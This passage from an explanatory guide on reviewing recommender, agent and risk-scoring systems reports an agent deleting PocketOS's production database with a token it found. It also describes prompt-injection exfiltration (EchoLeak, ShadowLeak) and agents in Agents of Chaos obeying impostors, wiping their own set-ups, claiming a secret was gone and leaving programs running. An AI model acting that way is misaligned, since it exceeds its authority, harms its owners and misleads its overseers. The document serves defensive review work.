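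### A defence for recommenders that use agents

Hou and colleagues demonstrated the review attack and built a two-part defence, which they tested on 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao.

Sieve, the part that deals with manipulation, uses a language model to extract specific claims from reviews, such as "the phone's battery lasts all day". It discards general praise and complaints, then merges claims that mean the same thing, so fifty reviews that make the same claim about the battery count once. The other part, Forage, which is not a security measure, searches again for product features that are scarce in the first results, because the agent can't recommend a product that the shop's search never returned. On one of the two sites, a single brand filled nearly half of the top ten.

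When the researchers added generic praise to every review, the last-placed product rose only two places with the full system, but 13 or 17 places, depending on the model, without the merging step. They also tried a stronger attack, in which a language model wrote specific but invented claims. The table shows how many places the product rose when GPT-5.5 did the ranking, in categories that averaged about 50 products.

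| Reviews containing an invented claim | No defence | SafeGEO, an existing defence | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 21 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 30 | 14 |

Sieve makes repeating a lie much less useful, but it does not check whether a claim is true. Someone who plants a few believable lies still gains about ten places, and against so few lies Sieve did no better than the older defence. A shop worried about a handful of skilled fakes needs to know who wrote the reviews.

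The defence also improved ordinary recommendations slightly. On Taobao, with GPT-5.5, the share of the top ten products that another language model judged relevant rose from 56.0 to 58.2 per cent, or about one more relevant product in every four or five lists. With the defence, each recommendation used about 197,000 tokens (fragments of text) instead of 87,000, and took 34 seconds instead of 20. Sieve alone used about 150,000 tokens and took 23 seconds. A shop could prepare the lists of claims in advance, which might avoid some of the extra processing while a customer waits.

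Merging repeated claims discards the number of people who made each one, and these measures may not capture that loss. If 400 buyers report that a heater caught fire and one reports that it didn't, the model receives one claim on each side. For safety complaints, a reviewer should make sure that the number of reports still reaches a person.

### Controls on accounts, rates and provenance

*Account controls* make a fake audience harder to create. A service can require a phone number or payment, give new accounts less influence, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. But payment is weak evidence of honesty. Bekavac and Mayer found that Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for other people. Anyone, including a propagandist, could buy that advantage. The 2025 code no longer applies those boosts, but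 the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, and outsiders can't see its effect.

*Rate controls* limit how much one account can contribute. If a music service counted at most 100 plays per account per day, Smith's bots would have needed more than 6,600 accounts to produce the same 661,440 plays a day. The limit would also affect a café that plays music all day, so the team should test it on past data to see which honest customers it would affect. Quietly ignoring the extra plays is often better than blocking the account, because a blocked attacker knows at once that something went wrong.

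*Provenance controls* record where a signal came from. A shop can give more weight to reviews from people who bought the product, and a video app can separate views that followed a search from views that started automatically. In Smith's case, the provenance of the plays mattered more than that of the songs. People do listen to AI music, so knowing that AI made a song wouldn't have exposed him.

Dealing with padded videos still means changing the signal itself, perhaps by ranking on the share of viewers who say a video was worth their time. The Facebook case suggests checking again a few months later, once uploaders have worked out the new rule.

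### Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes duties on online platforms, and the heaviest apply only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. Under Article 38, the largest services must offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

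Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must do the assessment at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider the design of the recommender, among other factors, and analyse how deliberate manipulation, including fake and automated use, affects the risks. This requirement covers gaming much more clearly than the AI Act's cybersecurity rules do. A short review's list of actors, attack paths and test results would be useful evidence for the assessment.

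Article 37 requires the platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year to check whether it has met its duties. Bekavac and Mayer cite other researchers' warning that these audits could turn into "audit-washing" without concrete methods. The dead ends that Bekavac and Mayer list suggest asking for the production weights, the definitions of labels, the prompts, and a record of which code actually runs.

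Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can require the largest platforms to explain how their recommenders work, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks. The Act doesn't say whether that data includes source code. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access to data. The other two breaches concerned the design of the blue checkmark and X's archive of advertisements, so the decision doesn't settle what the Act requires for ranking formulas.

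## Reviewing an agentic workflow

A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. An agent that handles invoices may itself pay the wrong account, after taking twenty steps that nobody read. Its reviewers therefore have to write down more at the start than they would for a chatbot.

The intended goal might be for the company to pay each genuine invoice once, on time and to the right account. It is harder to say what the agent optimises, but developers generally train and instruct agents to finish the tasks people give them. These goals differ when an agent can finish a task by doing something its owner would never have allowed. The stated objective therefore also has to cover the agent's authority and any unacceptable side effects, as in this invented example.

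| Part of the statement | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Match each new invoice to an order and draft a payment; stop when no unread invoices remain |
| Authority | Read the invoice mailbox and supplier records; email existing suppliers; draft payments up to £5,000 |
| Unacceptable side effects | Changing bank details, deleting records, sending one supplier's data to another, leaving programs running |
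| If something blocks the task | Stop and tell a named person in accounts |

The last row may look like a formality, but it covers the situation in which an agent destroyed a company's data in April 2026.

### A deleted database and no attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its production database, the live one that customers rely on, was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that a coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6.

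The agent's credentials didn't match, so it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data. A single request erased the database in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were.

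Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Crane writes that Railway didn't offer PocketOS a narrower token, while Abdelwahab writes that it did but that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, reviewers could have found that the token was too broad by listing every credential on the machine and checking what each one allowed.

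Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action whatever caused it. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking code changes, unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a request to a hosting company, not a git command, so the rule arguably didn't cover it. Lists of forbidden actions usually have gaps like this, which is one more reason to enforce limits outside the model.

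Reviewers can test for this kind of overreach by making an ordinary step fail. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a web address the user had named returned a "not found" error. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3 per cent of runs, such as trying addresses nobody had asked for. The best existing defence reduced this to 25 per cent, and the paper's own system reduced it to zero. All the published percentages would fit a test of only 12 runs, in which case the true rate for the paper's system could still be as high as 22 per cent.

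For the invoice agent, the team could let a password expire in the test copy or remove a supplier's record, then check whether the agent stops and reports the problem or tries to work around it.

### Mapping the workflow from input to action

A map of the workflow shows where untrusted text enters and what it could influence later.

| Step | Permission used | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Open an emailed invoice | Read the mailbox | A stranger's text joins the company's instructions |
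| Look up the supplier | Read supplier records | The stranger's text affects which private record the agent opens |
| Ask the supplier about an error | Send email | Company data can leave |
| Save a note for next time | Write to memory | Text from this invoice can affect later ones |
| Draft the payment | Create drafts | Text from the invoice becomes an amount and an account number |
| Release the payment | None; a person in accounts does it | The draft becomes real money |

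The permissions column should record what the agent's credentials actually allow. PocketOS would have wrongly listed its token's permissions as "manage web domains".

A map also helps testers work out where an attack stops. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a network of components that pass information to one another, and demonstrates this on AI-Q, NVIDIA's research assistant. AI-Q turns a user's question into several searches, summarises what it finds on the web and in uploaded documents, searches again to fill gaps, and formats a report.

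A hostile document planted in AI-Q's collection might fail because the search never returned it or because the summariser ignored it. To find out which, Ghosh and colleagues insert the hostile text directly between the search and the summariser, then look for its effects at each later step. This is quicker than writing a document the search will reliably return, and it lets testers recheck one component after an update.

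The shortcut assumes that an attacker could get hostile text to that point, so a team still needs at least one test in which the text arrives by its normal route. AI-Q also follows a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent that chooses its own tools can take a route nobody mapped, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can use an agent to steal data if the agent has access to private information, reads text that strangers can write, and can send information out. This combination is often called the lethal trifecta. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted text, and an agent that follows them retrieves the private information and sends it to the attacker.

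Removing any one of them breaks this path. If the invoice agent couldn't send anything out, a malicious invoice might still spoil its work, but the sender wouldn't receive the supplier records. If the agent read only text written by the company's own staff, outsiders couldn't instruct it, though it could still email the wrong file by accident. The outgoing channel is the easiest to overlook, because a web page or an image that loads automatically can carry data out just as an email can.

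*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's emails and documents. Copilot could read an outsider's email alongside internal files and follow instructions in it, and the software that displayed its answers could contact an outside server without the user clicking anything. An attacker could therefore have obtained confidential data by sending one email to an employee who later used Copilot. Researchers at the company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May without customers having to do anything.

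The researchers demonstrated the theft under controlled conditions, and nobody has reported a real victim. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Copilot had a filter for prompt injection, another for links, and a list of sites its display could contact, but the researchers got past all of them. Reviewers who find several filters on one path should still ask what an attacker would gain if every filter failed.

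*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the service's own servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. A team reviewing a hosted agent should find out which outgoing requests the supplier records and whether customers can see those records.

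The invoice agent's outgoing channel is probably the easiest of the three to restrict. The agent could write only to addresses already in the supplier records, using a fixed form. That wouldn't prevent every harm, because a forged invoice can still lead to a bad payment without any data leaving the company.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using a small group of agents and trying to break them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, who report the test in *Agents of Chaos*, built the agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord, where its owner and other people could talk to it. The agents could run any command on their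 machines and rewrite their own instruction files.

Many of the failures involved agents obeying people who had no right to instruct them. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher. Another refused to disclose a Social Security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the email itself, the agent sent all of it, including the number. One agent recognised an impostor who copied its owner's display name in a channel where they had already spoken. In a new private channel, it accepted the same impostor, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and reassigned administrative access.

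The side effects could be far out of proportion to the request. A researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the software and found the email still in the online mailbox.

Owners' ordinary instructions caused problems too. When an owner told an agent to check its email and reply when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had said when to stop. In a deliberate test, two agents replied to each other for about an hour. Agents also turned brief requests into background programs that would have run indefinitely.

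Outsiders could keep influencing one agent through its memory. A researcher persuaded it to save a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit later. The agent refused about half the instructions the researcher then added, but complied with all of them after the researcher reworded them. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. A review that tested each conversation separately would have missed this vulnerability.

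The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations of fake system messages, and another refused to alter stored emails. Two agents also rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen, so they would probably have rejected the claim even if it had been true.

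Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen. They didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, so readers can't use the study to estimate how often the failures happen. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against sharing an agent among several users or giving untrusted people direct access to it. A company that followed this advice would avoid some of the failures. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study provides less evidence about agents that run unattended. One of the eleven main cases, in which an agent sent a defamatory warning to its contacts, took place after the two weeks.

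Reviewers can still use the cases as a source of attack paths. For the invoice agent, they might send it instructions from a supplier who claims to be the finance director, or ask it to correct a record it has no tool to change.

### How Advai tested a fact-checking agent

The test of CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp, is closer to what an ordinary organisation could manage. Users send the service suspicious messages, images or links. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow*, the agent can search the web, visit pages and scan links for malicious sites. It keeps choosing among these tools until it is confident of a verdict, then drafts a report, which the system shortens into a note for the user.

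CheckMate and the testing company Advai began with four risks to the service: it might be wrong in normal use, scammers might make small changes to a message so that the agent judged it genuine, somebody might stop the service from answering, and it might produce harmful content. They tested the whole service from input to output rather than each component, and kept text, images and captioned images separate to compare them.

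Advai started by running 450 benchmark prompts to get a first impression. Human experts then wrote 386 prompts to look for new failures. Finally, a language model produced 380 variations on the experts' examples, to indicate how common those failures were. Programs did some of the marking, and people reviewed the results. Each test had a code that identified the type of input, the targeted harm and the attempt, so the team could trace any failure to its source.

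Advai spent 6 hours connecting to the service, 115 on human evaluation and 16 on building the automated stage. The total of 137 hours is more than three weeks' work for one person, and the foundation doesn't count the time that CheckMate's volunteers also gave. A team with only a few days could follow the same steps in the same order but would have to test only one or two of the risks.

CheckMate resisted a variety of attacks, which the foundation credits more to the service's design than to the choice of model. The service reviews inputs and outputs separately, involves people in evaluation, limits what users can send and receive, and handles each message in a single turn. A scammer also has to fool both the agent and the person who received the message.

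The foundation published no failure rates, so readers can't judge how strong the resistance was. The result also wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, which can send emails, keep notes and prepare payments. CheckMate's agent mostly reads things and writes a verdict, and its narrow role may be the most useful finding for agent designers.

### Which layers to test

The table applies the OWASP AI Exchange's four layers for penetration tests of agents to the invoice agent, and pairs each layer with a case that testing at that layer might have caught.

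| Layer | A test for the invoice agent | A related case |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | Does text in an invoice change the agent's task? | EchoLeak |
| Use of tools | Does the payment tool accept an altered account number? | The agent that wiped its email set-up |
| Infrastructure | Which credentials can the agent find, and can it edit its own logs? | PocketOS |
| Messages between agents | Can one agent pose as another or pass on planted rules? | The editable rules in *Agents of Chaos* |

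For a full red-team exercise, the AI Exchange recommends as the main method a separate guide that it produced with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It also suggests some additions for agents. Testers can pick a hostile goal, such as stealing the supplier records, and pursue it across several sessions by any route that works. They can also try to influence a main agent through a less protected one, or replace a tool with a tampered version.

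Testing by layer helps a team find and repair a faulty component, while pursuing a goal shows whether small faults in several components can combine to cause serious harm. In EchoLeak, the attacker needed faults in both the model's behaviour and the display, and a team that tested each layer alone might have rated both as minor. In a short review, a team could pursue one hostile goal from start to finish, then use the layers to list what it did not test.

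Memory doesn't have its own layer, although the AI Exchange lists it as a target for attackers. Testers can put a harmless marked instruction in one invoice, start a new session, and see whether the instruction affects the next invoice. They should also test for the ordinary failures that the AI Exchange recommends covering, such as a tool returning an error or a task stopping halfway, because these can happen without an attacker.

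### What protection costs in usefulness

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Separation keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that can act. Du and colleagues compared both kinds of defence with their own system, RATION, on several sets of simulated tasks. Each cell below shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

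| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 / 86.0 | 53.7 / 68.3 | 38.7 / 80.7 |
| Tool Filter (restricts the available tools) | 3.4 / 34.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 29.0 |
| Progent (checks each tool call against a policy) | 7.1 / 80.9 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 77.1 |
| CaMeL (separation) | 0.2 / 42.5 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 28.4 / 68.7 |
| Twin Agent (separation) | 0.7 / 51.4 | 0.3 / 13.3 | 20.5 / 62.5 |
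| RATION | 0.0 / 83.6 | 1.4 / 63.3 | 16.5 / 80.4 |

How much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the task. Progent hardly affected ordinary tasks in AgentDojo but prevented nearly all of them in AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. Separation has a similar problem because an agent often needs untrusted text to decide what to do next, just as the invoice agent needs the amount on the invoice. A company should therefore measure the lost usefulness on its own tasks rather than rely on a published average.

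RATION limits what an agent can do based on the user's request and records of similar tasks. If the user asks the agent to email one person, software outside the model blocks emails to anybody else. It also blocks tools that similar tasks haven't needed. If the agent makes unusually many tool calls or changes, the software pauses it and tells it to reconsider. Counting calls and changes catches harm that builds up from permitted actions, such as restarting a service so often that nobody can use it.

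In AgentDyn, limits taken from the request were the simplest part of the system, and they reduced the attack success rate from 53.7 to 9.1 per cent. The rest of the system reduced it to 1.4 per cent. This is encouraging for a short review, because a team can write a limit on recipients or total spending in an afternoon.

These results call for caution because Du and colleagues were testing their own system, and one in six attacks still succeeded in DTap, the hardest of the sets. In DTap's telecoms tasks, attacks tailored to RATION succeeded up to 15.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for the standard ones. Most of the successful tailored attacks had tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the original descriptions cut the success rate of the automated tailored attacks to 1.2 per cent. An attacker who could keep trying might also do better than these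 averages, as NIST found with its repeated attacks.

The researchers didn't measure human approval, logs or reversal, so the evidence for those controls comes mainly from cases. Approval works only if the right person gives it. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* asked for confirmation before it wiped its email set-up, but the researcher who wanted the email deleted confirmed twice without the owner's knowledge. The invoice agent's requests for payment approval should go to someone in accounts through a channel that neither the agent nor the supplier controls. Each request should show the account number from the supplier records beside the one on the invoice.

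A log needs to identify the agent and record its actions independently of what the agent reports. Railway's software treated the request to delete PocketOS's data like a request from any other program with the same token. If each agent has its own credential, staff can trace what it did and cut off its access without stopping other programs.

Being able to reverse the deletion would have helped PocketOS most. Reviewers should test reversal by deleting something in the copy and timing the recovery, because having a backup doesn't show that data can be restored quickly. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data.

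A data leak can't be undone, and a company may not be able to recall a payment. The invoice agent could reasonably be free to draft payments and file invoices, since staff can correct both. It shouldn't be able to release money or change a supplier's bank details, however well it does in the tests.

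## Reviewing a risk-scoring model

A bank's loan model gives each applicant a score, and a separate rule turns that score into a lending decision. Suppose higher scores mean a lower chance of default, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600. An applicant at 598 gets nothing and one at 601 gets the whole loan, although their estimated risks are nearly the same. People just below the cutoff can therefore gain a lot from a small change to their data.

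The threshold should reflect the cost of mistakes. If a repaid loan earns the bank £100 and a default loses it £900, lending breaks even when the chance of default is 10 per cent, because 0.1 × 900 = 0.9 × 100. A programme with limited places, like the hospital's, may use a ranking instead, in which case anyone who gains a place by gaming the score takes it from somebody else.

The loan model's intended goal might be to lend to people who will repay and turn away as few of them as possible. The developers trained the model to predict missed payments among past borrowers. The training data leaves out everybody the bank rejected, and this approach assumes that future applicants will fill in the form the way past ones did.

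### Who might change a score

Applicants, brokers and bank staff might all try to game a loan-scoring model. Many applicants never see the formula and apply only once, so they have little chance to learn what works. A broker who submits hundreds of applications a year can learn much more, and earns a fee each time one succeeds. The bank's staff may have the best access of all. A loan officer with a sales target can re-enter an applicant's income in slightly different ways until the score passes the cutoff of 600.

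Reviewers should therefore ask who enters each piece of data, who benefits from the result, and who sees enough results to work out the rule. These may be three different people.

### When a change is worth its cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a two-player game. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. "Contestant" sees the rule and then changes the data only if the gain from acceptance exceeds the cost of the change. Both players know that cost. Jury tries to classify people correctly by their original data, knowing that Contestant will respond to the rule.

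Suppose the loan is worth 100 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 2 per point. An applicant with an original score of x must pay 2 × (600 − x) to reach the threshold of 600. This is less than 100 whenever x is above 550, so everyone between 550 and 600 moves up to exactly 600. For example, someone at 560 pays 80 to gain 100. Someone at 540 would have to pay 120, so they leave their score as it is.

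The bank could raise the threshold to 650. Only applicants with original scores above 600 would then find the change worthwhile, so the bank would accept almost exactly the people it wanted in the first place. But applicants with honest scores between 600 and 650 would have to pay for a change they didn't previously need. The fix also fails if costs differ between applicants. An honest applicant at 610 who has to pay 4 per point would face a bill of 160, and would lose a loan the bank meant to offer.

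Hardt and colleagues prove that when the cost of gaming a classifier has a fairly simple structure, a program can efficiently learn a rule close to the best possible. For general cost functions, even finding a rule close to the best can be computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what each change would cost a spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were wrong.

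A bank might prefer to keep its formula secret, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence, because information can leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its results. Rejected applicants also have a reasonable interest in knowing why they were rejected.

### Gaming and real improvement

In one example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who learn this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads, which raises the number without making the child any better prepared.

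A borrower who pays off a credit card in response to the rule also raises their score, but may really have become more likely to repay. The Jury and Contestant model can't represent this because it always evaluates people on their original data. A bank that treated every response as gaming would punish some behaviour it should want.

Reviewers can distinguish a real reduction in risk from an attempt to game the score by asking whether the change would affect repayment if no model were scoring the borrower. Paying off a debt probably would, but moving it to a relative's card for the week of the application wouldn't. Some cases are hard to judge, such as a borrower who takes a money management course only because it adds ten points. In those cases, the bank needs to compare later repayment with that of similar borrowers.

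### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia began using a poverty index to target its social programmes. Interviewers collected information about each household, a formula turned it into a score, and households below a threshold qualified for benefits such as health insurance.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) documents how manipulation of the score changed over time. At first, some local politicians timed the household interviews around local elections. Then a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break coincided with the release of the formula to local officials and was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. An earlier working paper with the same title describes some of this as direct manipulation, in which somebody lowered households' scores.

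The timing and the link with elections suggest that officials were responsible for the manipulation at least as much as households were. A reviewer who looked only for families hiding a refrigerator from the interviewer might have missed the larger problem. The case also suggests that keeping the formula secret helped somewhat, since the break at the threshold appeared only after officials had the formula. But politicians had already exploited the system without the formula by choosing when the interviews took place.

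A break in the distribution is good evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't identify the households involved. Many families just below the line were really that poor, and cutting off everyone near the threshold would have hurt them.

### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, lets members choose a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that rises with the number and seriousness of the member's recorded diagnoses. The adjustment weakens what would otherwise be a strong reason for insurers to avoid sick people, but it also gives them a reason to record as many diagnoses as they can.

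*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives a hypothetical example. Mr Smith is 73 and has diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for a member of average risk, so his adjusted risk score of 0.912 brings it $10,943. A search of his medical records then shows that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which raises his score to 1.076 and the payment by 18 per cent, to $12,911.

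Mr Smith may well have the condition, so the new code could be accurate. The problem is that the government worked out its prices from traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to record everything. Researchers call the difference *coding intensity*, and it can come from thorough records as well as fraud. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, acknowledges in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the available data often can't separate the causes.

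There is also no threshold here, since nearly any extra diagnosis that counts can bring in money. An auditor therefore wouldn't expect scores to cluster at one value and has to compare members with similar people in traditional Medicare. For 2026, MedPAC projects that scores in private plans will be about 10 per cent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires the government to cut the scores by at least 5.9 per cent, which leaves them about 4 per cent too high.

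| Part of MedPAC's estimate for 2026 | Effect on payments |
|---|---|
| Coding intensity left after the cut | +$22 billion |
| Favourable selection | +$57 billion |
| Other differences | −$3 billion |
| **Total above traditional Medicare** | **$76 billion** |

Favourable selection means that people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. This can happen without anyone changing a code, so attributing the whole $76 billion to gaming would be a serious exaggeration. KFF attributes $28 billion of MedPAC's total to coding, while *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* quotes about $40 billion a year for coding alone.

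### The insurers' reply

Insurers dispute these estimates. In *MedPAC*, a memo from the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites a study by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. The study put the remaining effect of coding at 1.5 to 2 per cent, compared with an earlier MedPAC figure of 10 per cent. Buck also cites a report that a change in MedPAC's method nearly quadrupled its estimate of overpayments in 2024, although the programme had not changed.

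Much of the gap arises because the estimates are for different scoring models. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS introduced a new model that dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes insurers could easily exploit. The CMS study estimated what would have happened in 2022 under the new model, whereas the 10 per cent was for the old one. KFF considers the CMS result consistent with MedPAC's 4 per cent for 2026, because coding intensity tends to grow each year.

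The CMS study also assumed that insurers would not change their behavior. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) points out that the study therefore probably overstates how much the new model will help. A test of a loan rule has the same flaw if the applicants had never heard of the rule.

The Congressional Budget Office also puts the effect of coding at about 4 per cent after the cut, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). The insurers are right that the total depends heavily on method. But MedPAC and the budget office both estimate about 4 per cent, and the CMS study's figure is above zero under favourable assumptions, so it would be hard to argue that the current controls have removed the problem. The dispute continued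 in September, when MedPAC's chair defended the estimates at an insurers' event (Parduhn, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*, 2026).

### What the Medicare controls missed

The 5.9 per cent cut applies to every plan, however intensively it codes. In 2024, 16 per cent of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the cut, so those plans lost more from it than they had gained from coding. Eight insurers had coding intensity more than 20 per cent above traditional Medicare. The uniform cut therefore favours the most aggressive insurers over the careful ones, and MedPAC notes that plans with higher coding can afford to offer more benefits and attract more members.

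From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses that an insurer adds from a search of medical records unless the insurer can link them to a visit to a doctor or other provider. This is a provenance control, like giving more weight to reviews from people who bought the product. It probably won't end the practice, because KFF found that unlinked diagnoses made up only a third of those added through record searches in 2022, and insurers could try harder to link diagnoses to visits.

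The main audit programme takes a small sample of members from each contract and looks for diagnoses that their medical records don't support. In September 2026, a federal watchdog reported that two plans had often exaggerated their members' health needs, at a cost of almost $180 million over two years (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). In November, CMS proposed changes to its own audits that it thinks could recover about $9 billion for each payment year. The rule is not final, and the government hasn't recovered this money (EconoTimes, 2026, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*).

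This kind of audit looks for false codes, so it would not have caught Mr Smith's plan if his records supported the diagnosis. It does nothing about true codes when the price is based on the assumption that most people won't have them on file.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Sometimes the main risk in a scoring model comes from the operator. Amsterdam built Smart Check to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate further. The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register describes a model with 15 data points, trained on historical data. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post from The Digital Speaker, describes it as an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each data point adds to a score.

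The city took more care than most. It left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality, consulted outsiders and tested the model for bias. The first version unfairly singled out migrants and men, so the developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. Before the pilot, the city said the new version treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also expected the model to be better than its staff at identifying which applications were worth investigating.

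Amsterdam then tried the model on real applications. It was neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center, which presented a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The Digital Speaker reports that the bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly targeted Dutch nationals and women. The city dropped Smart Check after the pilot.

A correction that balances errors in old data may not balance them among new applicants, who can differ in ways nobody has measured. Reviewers should therefore repeat all the bias tests on new cases after each fix, and include groups that had no problem before. The old data may also reflect the habits of the staff who chose whom to investigate.

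Amsterdam's review partly succeeded, since the city learned that the model didn't work and stopped using it. When journalists asked for the code and documents, the city handed over everything at once. By contrast, Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. Both confirmed this for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

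### A published set of 27 questions

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) contains something close to a ready-made short review. The paper uses "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning predicts an individual's future and somebody makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. Its rubric has 27 questions, based on seven common shortcomings. For each shortcoming, the table gives a question about the bank's loan model.

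| Shortcoming | For the loan model |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Would a smaller loan or a lower rate change whether this person defaults? |
| The target may not measure what matters | Does one late payment really show that somebody can't repay? |
| Training data may not match the people now being scored | Have the applicants or the economy changed? |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | How often is the model wrong about people near 600? |
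| Errors may fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the model may not cure this | Who gets wrongly refused, and what explains the difference? |
| A real chance to contest decisions takes away some of the promised efficiency | Who hears appeals, and did the bank include their time in its costs? |
| People change their behaviour in response | Which data could an applicant, broker or employee alter? |

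A team could work through questions like these in an afternoon with the model's documentation and somebody who knows the business. The questions cover harms that need no attacker, which a catalogue of attacks does not. But answering them involves no testing, so a vendor's plausible answer might go unchallenged unless the team then tries to disprove it.

Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential systems, found that the shortcomings applied to all of them, and argued that redesign would not easily remove them. They think developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

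People also predict badly. If a bank scraps its model, loan officers will still have to guess who will repay, and their guesses may be harder to check. A fair comparison has to include whatever would replace the model, such as simpler rules, a lottery or giving help to everyone who qualifies.

Some redesigns also help a lot. Changing the hospital algorithm's target greatly reduced its bias, and the new Medicare model reduced the effect of coding. Both systems still had flaws afterwards, which Wang and colleagues could cite as support, but a flaw can remain without being serious enough to outweigh a system's benefits. The eight systems were also not a random sample.

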